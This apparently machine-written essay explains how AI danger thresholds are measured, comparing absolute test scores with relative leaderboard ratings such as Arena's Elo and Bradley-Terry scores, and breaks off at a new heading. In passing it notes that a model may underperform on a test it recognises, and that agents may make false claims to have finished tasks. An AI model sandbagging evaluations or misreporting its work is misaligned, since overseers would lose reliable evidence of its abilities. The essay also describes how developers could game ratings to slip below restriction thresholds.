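# Relative and absolute scales for judging when AI capabilities cross danger thresholds

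## What a danger threshold requires of a measurement

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which an AI developer or a law requires a safeguard, a restriction or a halt. Before releasing a model, developers test whether it has reached such a level, most often in cyberattack, biological weapons or the automation of AI research. The tests produce two broad kinds of numerical measure. The meaning of a relative measure, such as a ranking, depends on how other models perform, while an absolute measure depends only on what the model does on specified tasks.

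Suppose a developer has just finished a model, and its testers report three results. The model ranks second of ten on a leaderboard. It has a rating of 1,450, which the testers calculated from head-to-head comparisons with other models, much as chess federations rate players. It completes half of all tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. Which of these results could give the developer a reason not to release the model?

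A model's rank cannot show whether it has crossed a danger threshold. A model can be second of ten whether all ten are harmless or dangerous, and if two stronger competitors appear next month, it drops to fourth of twelve with its abilities unchanged. A rating carries more information, since the gap between two ratings predicts how often one model beats the other. But adding 500 points to every model's rating would leave those predictions unchanged, so a rating of 1,450 does not by itself indicate danger or safety. Of the three results, only success on half of eight-hour tasks describes what the model does regardless of its competitors. The developer would still need to consider what the tasks are, since eight hours of bookkeeping is very different from eight hours of breaking into a hospital's network, and would need some reason to think that succeeding half the time is too often.

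### Showing that a model is below the line, or above it

In the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, the leading AI companies agreed to set thresholds for severe risks that, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by the evaluator METR, which found that nine of twelve published company policies contain capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment and eight give conditions for halting development.

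These policies follow the logic of ordinary risk management. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) says that an organisation first sets its criteria for acceptable risk, then analyses the risk, and then compares the two to reach a decision. Setting the criteria first makes it harder to change them after seeing the result.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, object to current yes-or-no thresholds because they class a model just over the line as risky and one just under it as safe, however uncertain the evidence on both. They would prefer estimates of probability, which do seem to represent the evidence better. But a developer still has to release a model, withhold it or choose one of a few kinds of restricted release, so somebody must set a threshold for the probability at which that decision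 changes.

Most of the testing behind these decisions aims to show that a model is below the danger threshold. Testers usually use a rule-out test, a task easier than the dangerous one that any model with the dangerous ability should be able to do. If the model fails, it probably lacks the dangerous ability too. If it succeeds, the testers learn much less, because it may still be unable to do the harder task. To show that a model is above the threshold, they need other evidence, such as success at the dangerous task itself in a realistic simulation, or a trial in which people with the model do much better than people without it.

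Failed attacks are also weaker evidence than they look. Even a hundred of them prove only that these testers, with these tools and this much effort, did not get the model to succeed, whereas one completed attack proves that the model can complete it. Jackson and colleagues note that tests often underestimate what determined attackers achieve when they combine a model's output with software they already have. Anterola and colleagues add that a model may underperform on a test it recognises.

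Tests have not shown whether some strong models are above or below a danger threshold. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it reported that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model met its "High" threshold for biological risk, but applied the High safeguards anyway. Anthropic did much the same with Claude Opus 4. It could not rule out that the model had crossed its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, so it treated the model as if it had. A company's announcement that a model has reached a threshold may therefore mean only that the company's tests can no longer show that the model is below it.

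### Comparing with others and comparing with a standard

Educational testers faced the same problem decades earlier. In a 1963 article, the psychologist Robert Glaser distinguished two ways to interpret a test score. A norm-referenced interpretation compares a student with other students, for example by placing her in the top tenth of her year. A criterion-referenced interpretation compares her with a description of what someone at a given level can do, such as solve a quadratic equation. Glaser wanted the second kind to give information "independent of reference to the performance of others".

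Relative and absolute scales suit different decisions. New Learning Online's *Popham on the Types of Test* gives W. James Popham's example of a school principal who asks a teacher to pick the five best mathematics students for an enrichment class. The teacher needs a norm-referenced test because "best" is relative. A company choosing which AI model to buy also needs a relative scale. A developer deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release needs an absolute one, because a model can rank first and be harmless, or rank fifth and be dangerous.

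A criterion-referenced test may not be enough to set a danger threshold, because "criterion" has two meanings. Livingston (1980), in *Comments on criterion-referenced testing*, found both in Glaser's article: an absolute standard of quality, and a specification of the behaviour that a test covers. Later writers picked up one or the other. Glass (1976), in *Standards and Criteria*, argued that Glaser had mainly meant the behaviour, a scale running from no proficiency to perfect performance, and that others turned the criterion into a pass mark. A scale that describes what people can do at each point does not specify where they should pass, so somebody has to choose the pass mark.

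People are also bad at setting cutoffs. Glass reports an experiment in which eight judges used two respected methods to set a pass mark for a 180-question professional examination. Both methods were based on what a minimally competent candidate would know, but one gave a pass mark of 69% of questions correct and the other 46%. On Glass's rough assumptions about the spread of scores, 7% of candidates would pass under the first and 63% under the second. He concluded that only comparative judgments, such as whether performance has gone up or down, mean much in education.

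Glass's case against absolute thresholds applies to AI only in part. There is surely no exact level of skill at which a model becomes dangerous, just as there is no typing speed below which nobody can work as a secretary. Glass draws a parallel with toxicology, where researchers gave up on the "minimal lethal dose" in the 1920s because no dose just barely kills every animal. But they replaced it with another absolute measure, the dose that kills half the animals, rather than only ranking poisons, and regulators took the uncertainty into account when they chose limits. Glass would judge only by change, but he admits that this still requires deciding how much change is too much.

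### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Scores differ in what arithmetic they allow, as well as in what they compare a model with. The standard vocabulary for this comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946). On an ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, only the order has meaning, so any relabelling that keeps the order works equally well. On an interval scale, such as Centigrade temperature, equal differences are equal amounts, but the zero is a convention, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. Any formula *x′ = ax + b* (with *a* positive) gives an equally valid interval scale, as in the conversion from Centigrade to Fahrenheit. On a ratio scale, such as length of time, zero means none of the quantity, so "twice as long" makes sense, and only the unit can change (*x′ = ax*, with *a* positive).

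Statisticians have disputed this scheme from the start, and Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that people who use it ignore both the old criticisms and later advances in data analysis. The main trap for AI scores is simpler. A number can be on a ratio scale when the ability it measures is not. As the essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out, 20% on a benchmark is double 10%, but this doesn't show that the model became twice as capable. Likewise, eight hours is twice four, but that does not make the invented model above twice as able, or twice as dangerous, as a model that manages four hours.

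To decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, a developer needs only a scale that orders models relative to a fixed point. Mineral hardness is an ordinal scale, but a watchmaker can still require a crystal at least as hard as quartz, because the hardness of quartz does not change. Second place among ten models is also an ordinal measurement, but it does not show whether a model has crossed the threshold, since it depends on the other nine models, which do change. Equal intervals start to matter when the developer wants to know how far below the threshold a model is, or how soon its successor will cross it.

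### Moving, frozen and external reference points

The important feature of any measure is what stays fixed. Models can be compared with a moving, frozen or external reference point, and people often confuse the three.

A relative score compares a model with whatever other models exist today, so its reference point moves. *LLMEval-Fair* (2025), a research paper on testing language models, reports both relative and absolute scores. The absolute score is the percentage of available points that a model earns on 1,000 questions. The relative score is that score as a percentage of the current best model's, which was 93.67 for Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Pro. A model with an absolute score of 80 therefore gets a relative score of about 85.4. If a new leader scored 98, the relative score would fall to 81.6 even though the model had not changed, an effect measurement specialists call drift.

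Many company frameworks assess a new model by how much risk it adds beyond models already available. Jackson and colleagues see a danger in this, because each small addition can look acceptable while the total climbs. If every release added 10% to the risk and each developer compared its model only with the last one, ten releases would multiply the risk by about 2.6, though no developer would have seen an increase of more than 10%. The argument for comparing new models with available ones is that withholding a model prevents little harm if attackers can already get an equally good one elsewhere. That is a reasonable argument about what one company's decision achieves, but it doesn't show whether the overall level of danger is tolerable.

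A frozen reference point is a named past model, year or human group. For example, OpenAI's High threshold for biological risk uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. A fixed baseline becomes less relevant over time, because attackers can use newer tools and testers will struggle to find volunteers who still work as people did in 2021.

An external reference point is a specified task or harm, such as completing a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Whether a model completes the attack doesn't depend on how other models perform. The task can still become less realistic over time, for example when defenders change how they protect real networks.

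Many real measures mix these. Glass describes an Arizona rule that required students to reach "9.0 grade-equivalent units" in reading to finish school. This sounds like a standard of literacy, but 9.0 was defined as the median score of ninth-graders in September. The invented model's eight-hour result combines external tasks with a fixed group of people, whose working time supplied the eight hours. A trial that compares people with and without a model can also depend on other models, because the group without it may find a chatbot when searching the web.

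### What the measure needs

A measure used to define a danger threshold must keep the same meaning over time, be linked to harm, extend above the threshold, have a known error, and be reproducible by outsiders.

A threshold can lose its fixed meaning for trivial reasons. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one capability index. GPT-5 first scored 2.7 on it and later 150, because Epoch had changed how it set the scale. A threshold of 100 written under the old convention would have become meaningless after the change. The meaning of words can also shift. Jackson and colleagues criticise qualifiers such as "meaningful" and "significant", which each reader can stretch as models improve.

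The link to harm is harder to supply. For misuse, Anterola and colleagues start from

expected harm = *N* × *P* × *h*,

where *N* is the number of attempts a year, *P* the chance that an attempt succeeds and *h* the harm per success. With invented figures, 1,000 attempts at a 2% success rate and $5 million each give $100 million a year; a model that raises the success rate to 4% adds another $100 million. A test score matters to the threshold insofar as it helps someone estimate one of these terms. Often it covers only part of *P*. An attack that needs several stages succeeds with the product of their probabilities, so a model that turns even odds of good planning into certainty, where the remaining stages together succeed once in a thousand tries, moves the whole from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000. A perfect score on planning questions would not reveal that.

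Companies do not always link their capability thresholds to the harms they want to prevent. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the company only partial credit because it does not explicitly link its capability thresholds to that definition.

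A test needs room to measure capability above the threshold. If every strong model scores near the top, the test cannot rule anything out or show how far past the threshold a model has gone. Testers call this saturation. Anterola and colleagues report that a set of long-form questions on biological threats is saturated. On a test of practical virology knowledge, by contrast, leading models scored about 52% and experts roughly 22%, so a threshold at expert level would still leave room for measurement above it.

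When a result is close to a danger threshold, its margin of error determines whether we can tell if the threshold has been crossed. In Anthropic's trials, people with Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as well on laboratory protocols as people without it, just below the threshold of 2 that the company had set beforehand. Anterola and colleagues point out that the trials were small and that the figures came without confidence intervals. If the uncertainty were even 0.1 in each direction, the true value could be above or below 2. In *AI Measurement Science*, Truong and Koyejo (2025) treat this as part of the difference between scoring a model and measuring it, because measuring also requires knowing what property the score reflects and how much of a difference is noise.

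Finally, outsiders need to be able to repeat the test, or they must take the developer's word for whether a model has crossed the threshold. Companies often rely on internal tests that nobody else can run. The need for repeatable tests also conflicts with the need for tests linked to harm. Among the biological tests that Anterola and colleagues reviewed, they judged Anthropic's expert trials the most relevant to real risk, but no outsider can replicate those trials. Question sets are far easier to share, but they cover only one or two stages of an attack.

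## How pairwise comparisons become ratings

A rating like the 1,450 in the invented example begins with someone comparing two models and picking the better one. The best-known AI ratings of this kind come from Arena, a public website that university researchers launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types in any question, two models answer it, and the visitor votes for one or declares a tie before the site reveals their names. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they ask for comparisons because it is hard to get many different people to apply the same marking scheme.

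Arena's (2026) text leaderboard of 22 November 2026 covered 427 models and used 9.2 million votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 1,527 points, 7 more than the second-placed model.

### From votes to a rating

Arena first calculated its scores with the Elo system, which the United States Chess Federation adopted in 1960. Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Ranking Unraveled*, give the formula. The chance *p* that A beats B depends only on the gap between their ratings:

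*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where *d* is A's rating minus B's. Every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, or an expected win rate of about 91%. A lead of 200 points means about 76%, and a lead of 100 about 64%. Gemini 4 Carbon's lead of 7 points means 51%.

After each match, both ratings move towards the result:

new rating = old rating + *K* × (*S* − *p*).

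*S* is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a tie, and *K* sets how far a single result can move a rating. With *K* at 32, a common choice, a favourite rated 200 points above its opponent gains about 8 points by winning and loses about 24 by losing. An upset moves the ratings more because it was less likely under the formula.

The problem with this rule is that the ratings depend on the order of the matches. Suppose A and B both start at 1,000 and each wins once. If A wins first, the ratings become 1,016 and 984. B's win is then a mild upset and moves 17.5 points from A to B, which leaves A on 998.5 and B on 1,001.5. If B had won first, A would have finished ahead. This makes some sense in chess, where players improve and recent games are better evidence of their current skill, but a model with fixed weights doesn't improve between matches.

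Until December 2023 LMSYS, the research group that ran the site at the time, dealt with the order problem by shuffling the votes 1,000 times and recalculating. It then switched to the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* update explains that the group had the entire history of votes and that most AI models don't change, so it didn't need to update ratings one match at a time.

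The Bradley-Terry model uses the same curve as Elo, usually written in different units. Each model *i* has a strength θᵢ, and

*p*ᵢⱼ = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ))

is the chance that *i* beats *j*. If *w*ᵢⱼ is the number of times *i* beat *j*, the likelihood of all the votes together is

*L*(θ) = ∏ (*p*ᵢⱼ)^(*w*ᵢⱼ) × (*p*ⱼᵢ)^(*w*ⱼᵢ),

with one such term for every pair of models. A computer searches for the strengths that make *L* as large as possible, which means the strengths under which the actual votes were least surprising. The order of the votes doesn't appear in the formula. One unit of θ equals about 174 Elo points.

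With two models, the fit reproduces the win rate. If A beat B in 64 of 100 votes, *L* is largest when *p* is 0.64, so A's rating is 100 points higher. With more models, the fit can also predict results for pairs that were never compared. Suppose A beats B three times out of four, B beats C three times out of four, and A has never been compared with C. The odds multiply, so the predicted odds of A beating C are 3 × 3 = 9 to 1, or nine wins in ten. A new model can therefore be ranked among 427 models after being compared with only some of them.

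Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, note that online Elo scores never converge to the true strengths, while the batch Bradley-Terry fit does, if true strengths exist. The advantage is less clear in practice. Daynauth and colleagues fitted both systems to three quarters of an Arena dataset and predicted the remaining votes. Elo scored 0.90 on a standard accuracy measure and Bradley-Terry scored 0.82, partly because Bradley-Terry overrated GPT-4 Turbo, which won most of its matches.

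### Why a rating names no ability

Adding 500 points to every rating leaves the predictions unchanged because the formula uses only the difference between two ratings. If we add any constant *c* to both, the gap between A and B becomes (θ_A + *c*) − (θ_B + *c*), which is still θ_A − θ_B. The likelihood of the votes doesn't change either, so we can use votes to estimate the differences between ratings but not to choose between the original and shifted ratings, however many votes we collect.

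Somebody therefore has to choose where the scale sits. Chiang and colleagues set one model's strength to zero. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) sets the average strength to zero. Arena, formerly LMArena, fixes the score of one model, called the anchor. According to the site's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, the anchor is Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from 2023, and its score is 1,114.

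With that anchor, a score of 1,527 means that a model is 413 points above Mixtral and that Arena's visitors would prefer its answers to Mixtral's about 92% of the time. The score still doesn't describe anything the model can do. Three chess beginners would get the same ratings as three grandmasters if the results within each group were the same. Adding one of the beginners to the grandmasters' group would show which group was stronger, but we would still have to watch the beginner play to find out what level of chess the ratings represent.

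The same two models can also be close together or far apart depending on the questions. Chiang and colleagues took 30 prompts from each of several topics and had GPT-4 Turbo judge GPT-4's answers against those of Llama 2 70B, a weaker open model. GPT-4 won 53% of the time on film recommendations and 97% on programming games in Python, which correspond to gaps of about 23 and 585 Elo points. The exact numbers mean little with only 30 prompts per topic, but an overall rating clearly averages over whatever people happened to ask.

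### What Arena's organisers have to decide

Even the gaps between ratings depend partly on how the organisers count the votes. Ties are common, and LMSYS counted each one as half a win and half a loss. If A wins 50% of votes, B wins 20% and the rest are ties, A's share is 65% and its lead is about 108 points. If the organisers discarded the ties, A would have five out of every seven votes and a lead of about 159 points.

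Ameli and colleagues argue for modelling ties directly. They build on an older method in which a judge declares a tie whenever the difference between two answers falls below a threshold, which is estimated along with the ratings. They found that a single threshold for all pairs fitted Arena's ties badly, with errors above 10%, and that letting it vary between pairs reduced the error about a hundredfold.

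Ratings also depend on whether the regression corrects for style. People tend to like long answers with headings and bullet points, so LMSYS (2024) added answer length and three kinds of formatting to the regression, which gives each a score just as it does each model. The models' scores then estimate how they would do if their answers had the same length and formatting. LMSYS reported that GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models after this correction, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

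Arena still uses a Bradley-Terry fit, with further corrections recorded in its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Since July 2025 the fit has given less weight to pairings that occur often, so that popular models don't dominate it. Since September 2025 a filter has removed votes from people with statistically odd voting patterns. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that the site converts into contests. It found that these votes favoured the model on the left, and also models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier part of the chat, and it corrected for both biases. These corrections are sensible, and the ranking code is public, but each correction can cause the ratings to drift.

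### How easily the order changes

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how few votes would have to be removed to change the leader. Trying every set of votes would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the most influential ones and fitted the ratings again. In a public Arena dataset with 39,716 votes, excluding ties, removing 9 votes moved one version of GPT-4 Turbo ahead of another into first place. Removing 5 changed which model ranked fifth. When an AI judged the answers instead of people, removing 4 of 34,297 votes changed the leader.

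They ran the same test on MT-Bench, a smaller set of difficult questions judged mostly by graduate students, and had to remove 83 of the 2,575 votes, about 3%, to change the leader. They suggest that expert judges and better questions made the ranking more robust. That may be right, but the leader on MT-Bench had also won 63% of its direct matches against the runner-up, compared with 55% on Arena, and a larger lead takes more votes to overturn.

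These are worst cases. Losing nine votes at random would almost never change the order, and removing even the worst nine barely moves a score. It changes the order because the top two scores were nearly equal. Removing those nine votes would therefore have changed which model was covered by a rule for only the top-ranked model, but would have had almost no effect on a rule for every model within 100 points of the top. Deliberate interference is more worrying. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a few hundred planted votes, among 1.7 million, significantly changed the top of the ranking.

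Companies can also influence their scores without manipulating the votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected Arena matches from January to March 2025 and identified 27 variants that Meta had tested privately before releasing Llama 4. A company that tests many variants and publishes only the best score benefits from luck, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. In a simulation centred on a score of 1,200, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points.

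The researchers also tried this on the real site by submitting the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimated that the boost is about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and that it shrinks to nothing as new votes come in. It also pointed out that the confidence intervals of the two identical models overlapped.

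The two estimates differ mainly in the assumed spread of the variants' scores. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 20 is on average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 50 about 2.2. A boost of 50 points from 20 variants therefore implies a standard deviation of about 27 points, while 11 points from 50 variants implies about 5. Some of the larger spread could reflect real differences between variants. Picking a variant that really is better doesn't make its score wrong, and Arena says that helping companies find their best model is a good thing. The lasting error is therefore probably closer to Arena's figure, at least for a model that keeps collecting votes after release. But overlapping intervals don't undermine the experiment with identical models, because they mean that a 17-point difference can easily arise by chance, and a company exploits chance when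 it publishes only the higher score.

Arena still lets companies test several variants in private. Under its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* policy, it now labels the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version.

Singh and colleagues also found that companies could train models specifically to do well on Arena. As they raised the share of Arena conversations in a model's training data from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by an AI, so the result doesn't show how much the model would gain with human voters.

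If a rating triggered safety restrictions, companies would want low scores instead of the high ones they want on a leaderboard. They could use the same methods to lower a score that they use to raise one. For example, a company could test 20 variants and submit the one that happened to score below the threshold.

### Cycles

A rating system ranks all models in a single order. No such order can match the results if A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, because A would have to be rated above itself. Statisticians call such results non-transitive, and rock-paper-scissors has the same structure.

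Cycles can arise among AI models because the models have different strengths. Suppose visitors ask equally often about computer security, poetry and law, and always prefer the stronger model's answer:

| Topic | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer security | A | B | C |
| Poetry | B | C | A |
| Law | C | A | B |

A beats B on security and law, B beats C on security and poetry, and C beats A on poetry and law. Each wins two thirds of its votes against one rival and a third against the other. The Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same rating, so it wrongly predicts an even split of votes between every pair. The equal ratings also don't show that A is the best at computer security, which somebody worried about cyberattacks would want to know.

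Real chat votes seem to contain few strong cycles. Chiang and colleagues' early results include one in which Mixtral beat GPT-3.5 with 51% of votes, GPT-3.5 beat Claude 2.1 with 51%, and Claude 2.1 beat Mixtral with 52%. Each pair had between 350 and 870 votes, so chance alone could produce margins that small. Daynauth and colleagues examined every chain of three models in which the first beat the second and the second beat the third. The Bradley-Terry ranking kept the models in that order for 77% of chains on Arena data and 57% on a smaller dataset. However, a standard test found no statistically significant inconsistency in either dataset, so many of the exceptions may come from near-ties.

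Giving each model a rating for each subject would solve the problem in the table. Arena already publishes separate rankings for coding, mathematics and other categories. But a security ranking would still only put models in order.

### Votes and dangerous ability

Most Arena users don't ask for help with cyberattacks, and most couldn't judge the quality of that help. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students check a sample of votes, spending three to five minutes on each with a search engine. The students agreed with the original voters between 73% and 83% of the time, and much of the remaining disagreement came from voters who had missed factual errors. Voters comparing two sets of instructions for growing a virus would do far worse, because the only real way to check the instructions is to try them in a laboratory.

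Safety training makes the votes even less informative. A model that can explain how to build a weapon but refuses to may lose the vote to a model that lacks the knowledge but answers confidently. The model with the dangerous knowledge would then get the lower rating. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that their study measures helpfulness and overlooks safety.

Arena's ratings can also miss large differences in what models can do. In November 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, which had joined the leaderboard in February, had 1,503 points, and Claude Fable 5.2, a much newer model from the same company, had 1,502. Visitors to a chat site evidently like the two about equally, but that doesn't show that the models are equally good at breaking into a network over several hours.

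In October 2026, Arena introduced an Alignment Index, which uses records of AI agents at work to count failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task. The index is much more relevant to safety than votes on chat answers, but it measures how often agents misbehave, and a well-behaved agent may still be capable of serious harm if someone misuses it.

The case for pairwise ratings is stronger when models compete at the dangerous skill itself. If some models attacked computer networks while others defended them, an attacker's rating would measure its skill at breaking in. The gap between the attacker's and defender's ratings would also give the probability that an attack succeeds, which is one of the terms in the formula for expected harm. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe an existing contest that rates opposing sides together, RedTeam Arena, which places AI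 models, the people trying to break them and the phrases those people are trying to elicit on one scale. Pairwise ratings also suit persuasion, because a person's vote for the more convincing argument is direct evidence of the skill.

Even then, the rating depends on the opponents. Suppose an attacking model and a defending model both have 1,500 points, so half of all attacks succeed. A year later both sides are much better, and half of all attacks still succeed. The ratings haven't changed, but a hospital that hasn't updated its software since the first contest is now in much greater danger. If the organisers had kept last year's defender in the contest, the gap between its rating and the attackers' ratings would have grown. Similarly, a model that wins 90% of its matches in a persuasion contest may be the best of a group that never changes anyone's mind. Including fixed defences and human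 experts in the contests would help, because both provide a comparison from outside the group of models.

### What pairwise ratings do well

Pairwise ratings have no highest possible score, so they don't saturate as fixed tests do. Ratings can keep rising as long as people prefer each new model to the last. If five successive models each beat the previous one 64% of the time, the fifth is rated 500 points above the starting model, and the formula predicts that it would beat the starting model 95% of the time.

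However, judges may become unable to tell the leading models apart. In November 2026, the first and tenth models on Arena's text leaderboard were only 26 points apart, so visitors would prefer the first about 54% of the time. The leading models may be that similar, or they may differ in ways people cannot see in a chat.

The judgments are also easy to collect, because anyone can say which of two answers they prefer without writing an answer key or agreeing on what deserves seven out of ten. The organisers can reduce the number of votes needed by choosing pairs whose results are still uncertain. In a simulation by Chiang and colleagues, this method needed 4,400 votes to estimate the models' win rates as precisely as random pairing did with 6,800.

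With enough votes, pairwise comparisons can separate models that are almost the same. About 50 direct votes are usually enough to show that a 100-point lead is more than luck, but a 7-point lead takes nearly 10,000. Such comparisons are useful to a developer who has already run expensive tests of dangerous ability on one model and now has a slightly newer version. Security experts could compare attack plans from the two versions without knowing which is which. If they prefer the new version's plans about half the time, the old test results probably still apply, at least to planning. If they prefer the new plans three times out of four, the developer should run the tests again.

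## Why relative scores change when the model does not

Suppose a regulator restricts every model rated above 1,100. Three models, A, B and C, have strengths of 0, 200 and 400 Elo points, and the leaderboard's organisers keep the average rating at 1,000. The average strength is 200, so they add 800 to each strength and publish ratings of 800, 1,000 and 1,200, which puts only C above the threshold.

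Then D, a much better model with a strength of 800, joins the leaderboard. The average strength rises to 350, so the organisers now add only 650 to each strength.

| Model | Strength | Before D, average fixed at 1,000 | After D, average fixed at 1,000 | After D, A fixed at 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 800 | 650 | 800 |
| B | 200 | 1,000 | 850 | 1,000 |
| C | 400 | 1,200 | 1,050 | 1,200 |
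| D | 800 | – | 1,450 | 1,600 |

C's rating falls to 1,050, so the restrictions no longer apply to it, although it is as capable as before. If the organisers fix A's rating at 800 instead of fixing the average, they add 800 to every strength both before and after adding D, so the existing ratings don't change. The gaps between the models' ratings are the same either way, so both methods predict the same results.

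### Do stronger newcomers drag old ratings down?

Many people think a model's relative score always changes, even when the model does not. In May 2026, mayerwin presented *Arena AI Model ELO History*, a tracker of Arena ratings, on the programmers' forum Hacker News. It was meant to show whether companies' models get worse after launch. One reply objected that new models are better on average, so any existing model is "mathematically guaranteed" to lose rating points over time.

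A model's win rate can change when new opponents are added, even if the model does not. If C plays A and B equally often, it wins 83% of its matches. Once it also plays D equally often, it wins only 59%. But a Bradley-Terry rating takes the strength of the opponents into account. The formula predicts that C will lose to D ten times out of eleven, so losing that often is no reason to lower C's rating. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and the anchor is fixed, the old strengths still fit all the old results, and D's strength is the only new number needed to fit the new ones. The old ratings may still vary because the number of votes is limited, but adding new models doesn't systematically raise or lower them.

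Another reply in the thread pointed out that the other ratings in the tracker didn't drop when Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared in June 2025. A single launch is weak evidence, but the lack of a drop is what we would expect from Arena's formula, which fixes Mixtral 8x7B at 1,114.

The common claim does hold for online Elo, where each match transfers points from one player to the other. Suppose D enters with a rating of 1,000, when A, B and C have 800, 1,000 and 1,200. The four models have 4,000 points in total, and no match can change that if *K* is the same for all of them. D wins points from the others until the gaps are about right, at 650, 850, 1,050 and 1,450. The organisers got the same ratings by fixing the average, which for four models is equivalent to fixing the total. If D had entered at 1,600, the others would have kept their points.

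An online system therefore drifts whenever newcomers enter with the wrong rating. Its ratings also depend on the choice of *K*. Daynauth and colleagues tried 100 values for the settings of three rating systems, and Elo's accuracy varied the most. Arena avoided both problems by dropping online updating in December 2023.

### Moving the anchor

Ratings can drift if the organisers replace the anchor. The natural method is to fix the new anchor at whatever rating it has on the day of the change. If that rating is 10 points too high, every rating on the leaderboard will be 10 points too high from then on.

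The anchor can also make other models' scores drift even though its own score is fixed. Suppose voters grow tired of Mixtral's writing style, and it loses 30 points relative to every other model. Arena would still publish 1,114 for Mixtral, so every other model's published score would rise by 30 points.

Arena's leaderboard for AI agents had no fixed anchor when it launched in June 2026. Its scores come from user sessions, not votes between pairs of answers. Arena gives each session a randomly chosen model and estimates how much better sessions go with that model than with the average model in the pool. Suppose three models succeed in 50%, 60% and 70% of sessions. Their average is 60%, so the best one scores +10. If a model that succeeds in 90% of sessions joins, the average rises to 67.5%, and the former leader drops to +2.5. According to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*, Arena began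 anchoring the scores to a set of established models in November 2026, "so a model's score doesn't drop just because the field average changes".

### Cycles and uneven matchmaking

Even when one model's rating is fixed as an anchor, adding a new model can change the other ratings if the results are non-transitive. Suppose model X is fixed at 1,000 and model Y beats it in 64 of 100 matches, which gives Y a rating of 1,100. A new model, Z, then plays 100 matches against each of them, beating Y 64 times but X only 36 times. Each model has now won 100 of its 200 matches, so the Bradley-Terry fit rates all three at 1,000. Y has lost 100 points, although its record against X has not changed.

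A newcomer can also raise an old rating. If Z had beaten X half the time but lost to Y nine times out of ten, the fit would have raised Y's rating, because Y would have done better against Z than its 100-point lead over X implies.

The size of the shift depends on how often the organisers match each pair of models. If X and Y had played 1,000 matches instead of 100, with Y still winning 64%, Z's arrival would have lowered Y's rating only to about 1,085. Neither 1,000 nor 1,085 is the correct rating, because the three models form a cycle.

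Arena has matched some models far more often than others. Singh and colleagues found that between January and March 2025, the most heavily used Google and OpenAI models took part in up to 34% of a day's matches, while Reka, a small company, never exceeded 3.3%. In the Arena dataset that Daynauth and colleagues studied, the number of matches per model ranged from 954 to 30,416. Four rating systems predicted unseen results on those data with accuracies from 0.77 to 0.90, but their accuracies were all 0.87 or 0.88 on a smaller dataset in which all models had played about equally often.

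If the Bradley-Terry model were exactly right, uneven matchmaking would make some ratings less precise but wouldn't bias them. The amount of bias therefore depends on how badly the model fits. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) cites a 2018 analysis in which the Bradley-Terry model did not fit matches between about 200 chess programs well. Arena's chat votes contain few strong cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so newcomers probably move old ratings very little in this way. The same may not be true of contests in which models attack and defend computer networks, because an attack can work well against one kind of defence and fail completely against another.

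### Retired models

Arena can't keep offering every old model, partly because companies switch them off. Singh and colleagues counted 47 models that Arena had officially retired and another 205 that it had almost stopped showing to visitors without announcing it. Arena still uses retired models' old matches to calculate ratings, which preserves the links between models that were never compared directly, but nobody can add new votes to those links.

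Direct matches between very old and very new models would add little information per vote anyway, because the result is nearly certain. The standard error of an estimated gap, in Elo points, is about

174 / √(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)),

where *n* is the number of votes and *p* is the chance that the stronger model wins. With 1,000 votes, the error is about 11 points for two equal models and about 56 points for two models that are 800 points apart.

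If each generation of models is compared only with the ones before and after it, the relative ratings of distant generations depend on a chain of comparisons. Random errors partly cancel out along the chain, so nine links with an error of 11 points each give a total error of about 33 points. Systematic errors add up, so if voters favoured the newer model by 5 points at each of the nine links, the last generation would be rated 45 points too high relative to the first.

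### Changes in questions and voters

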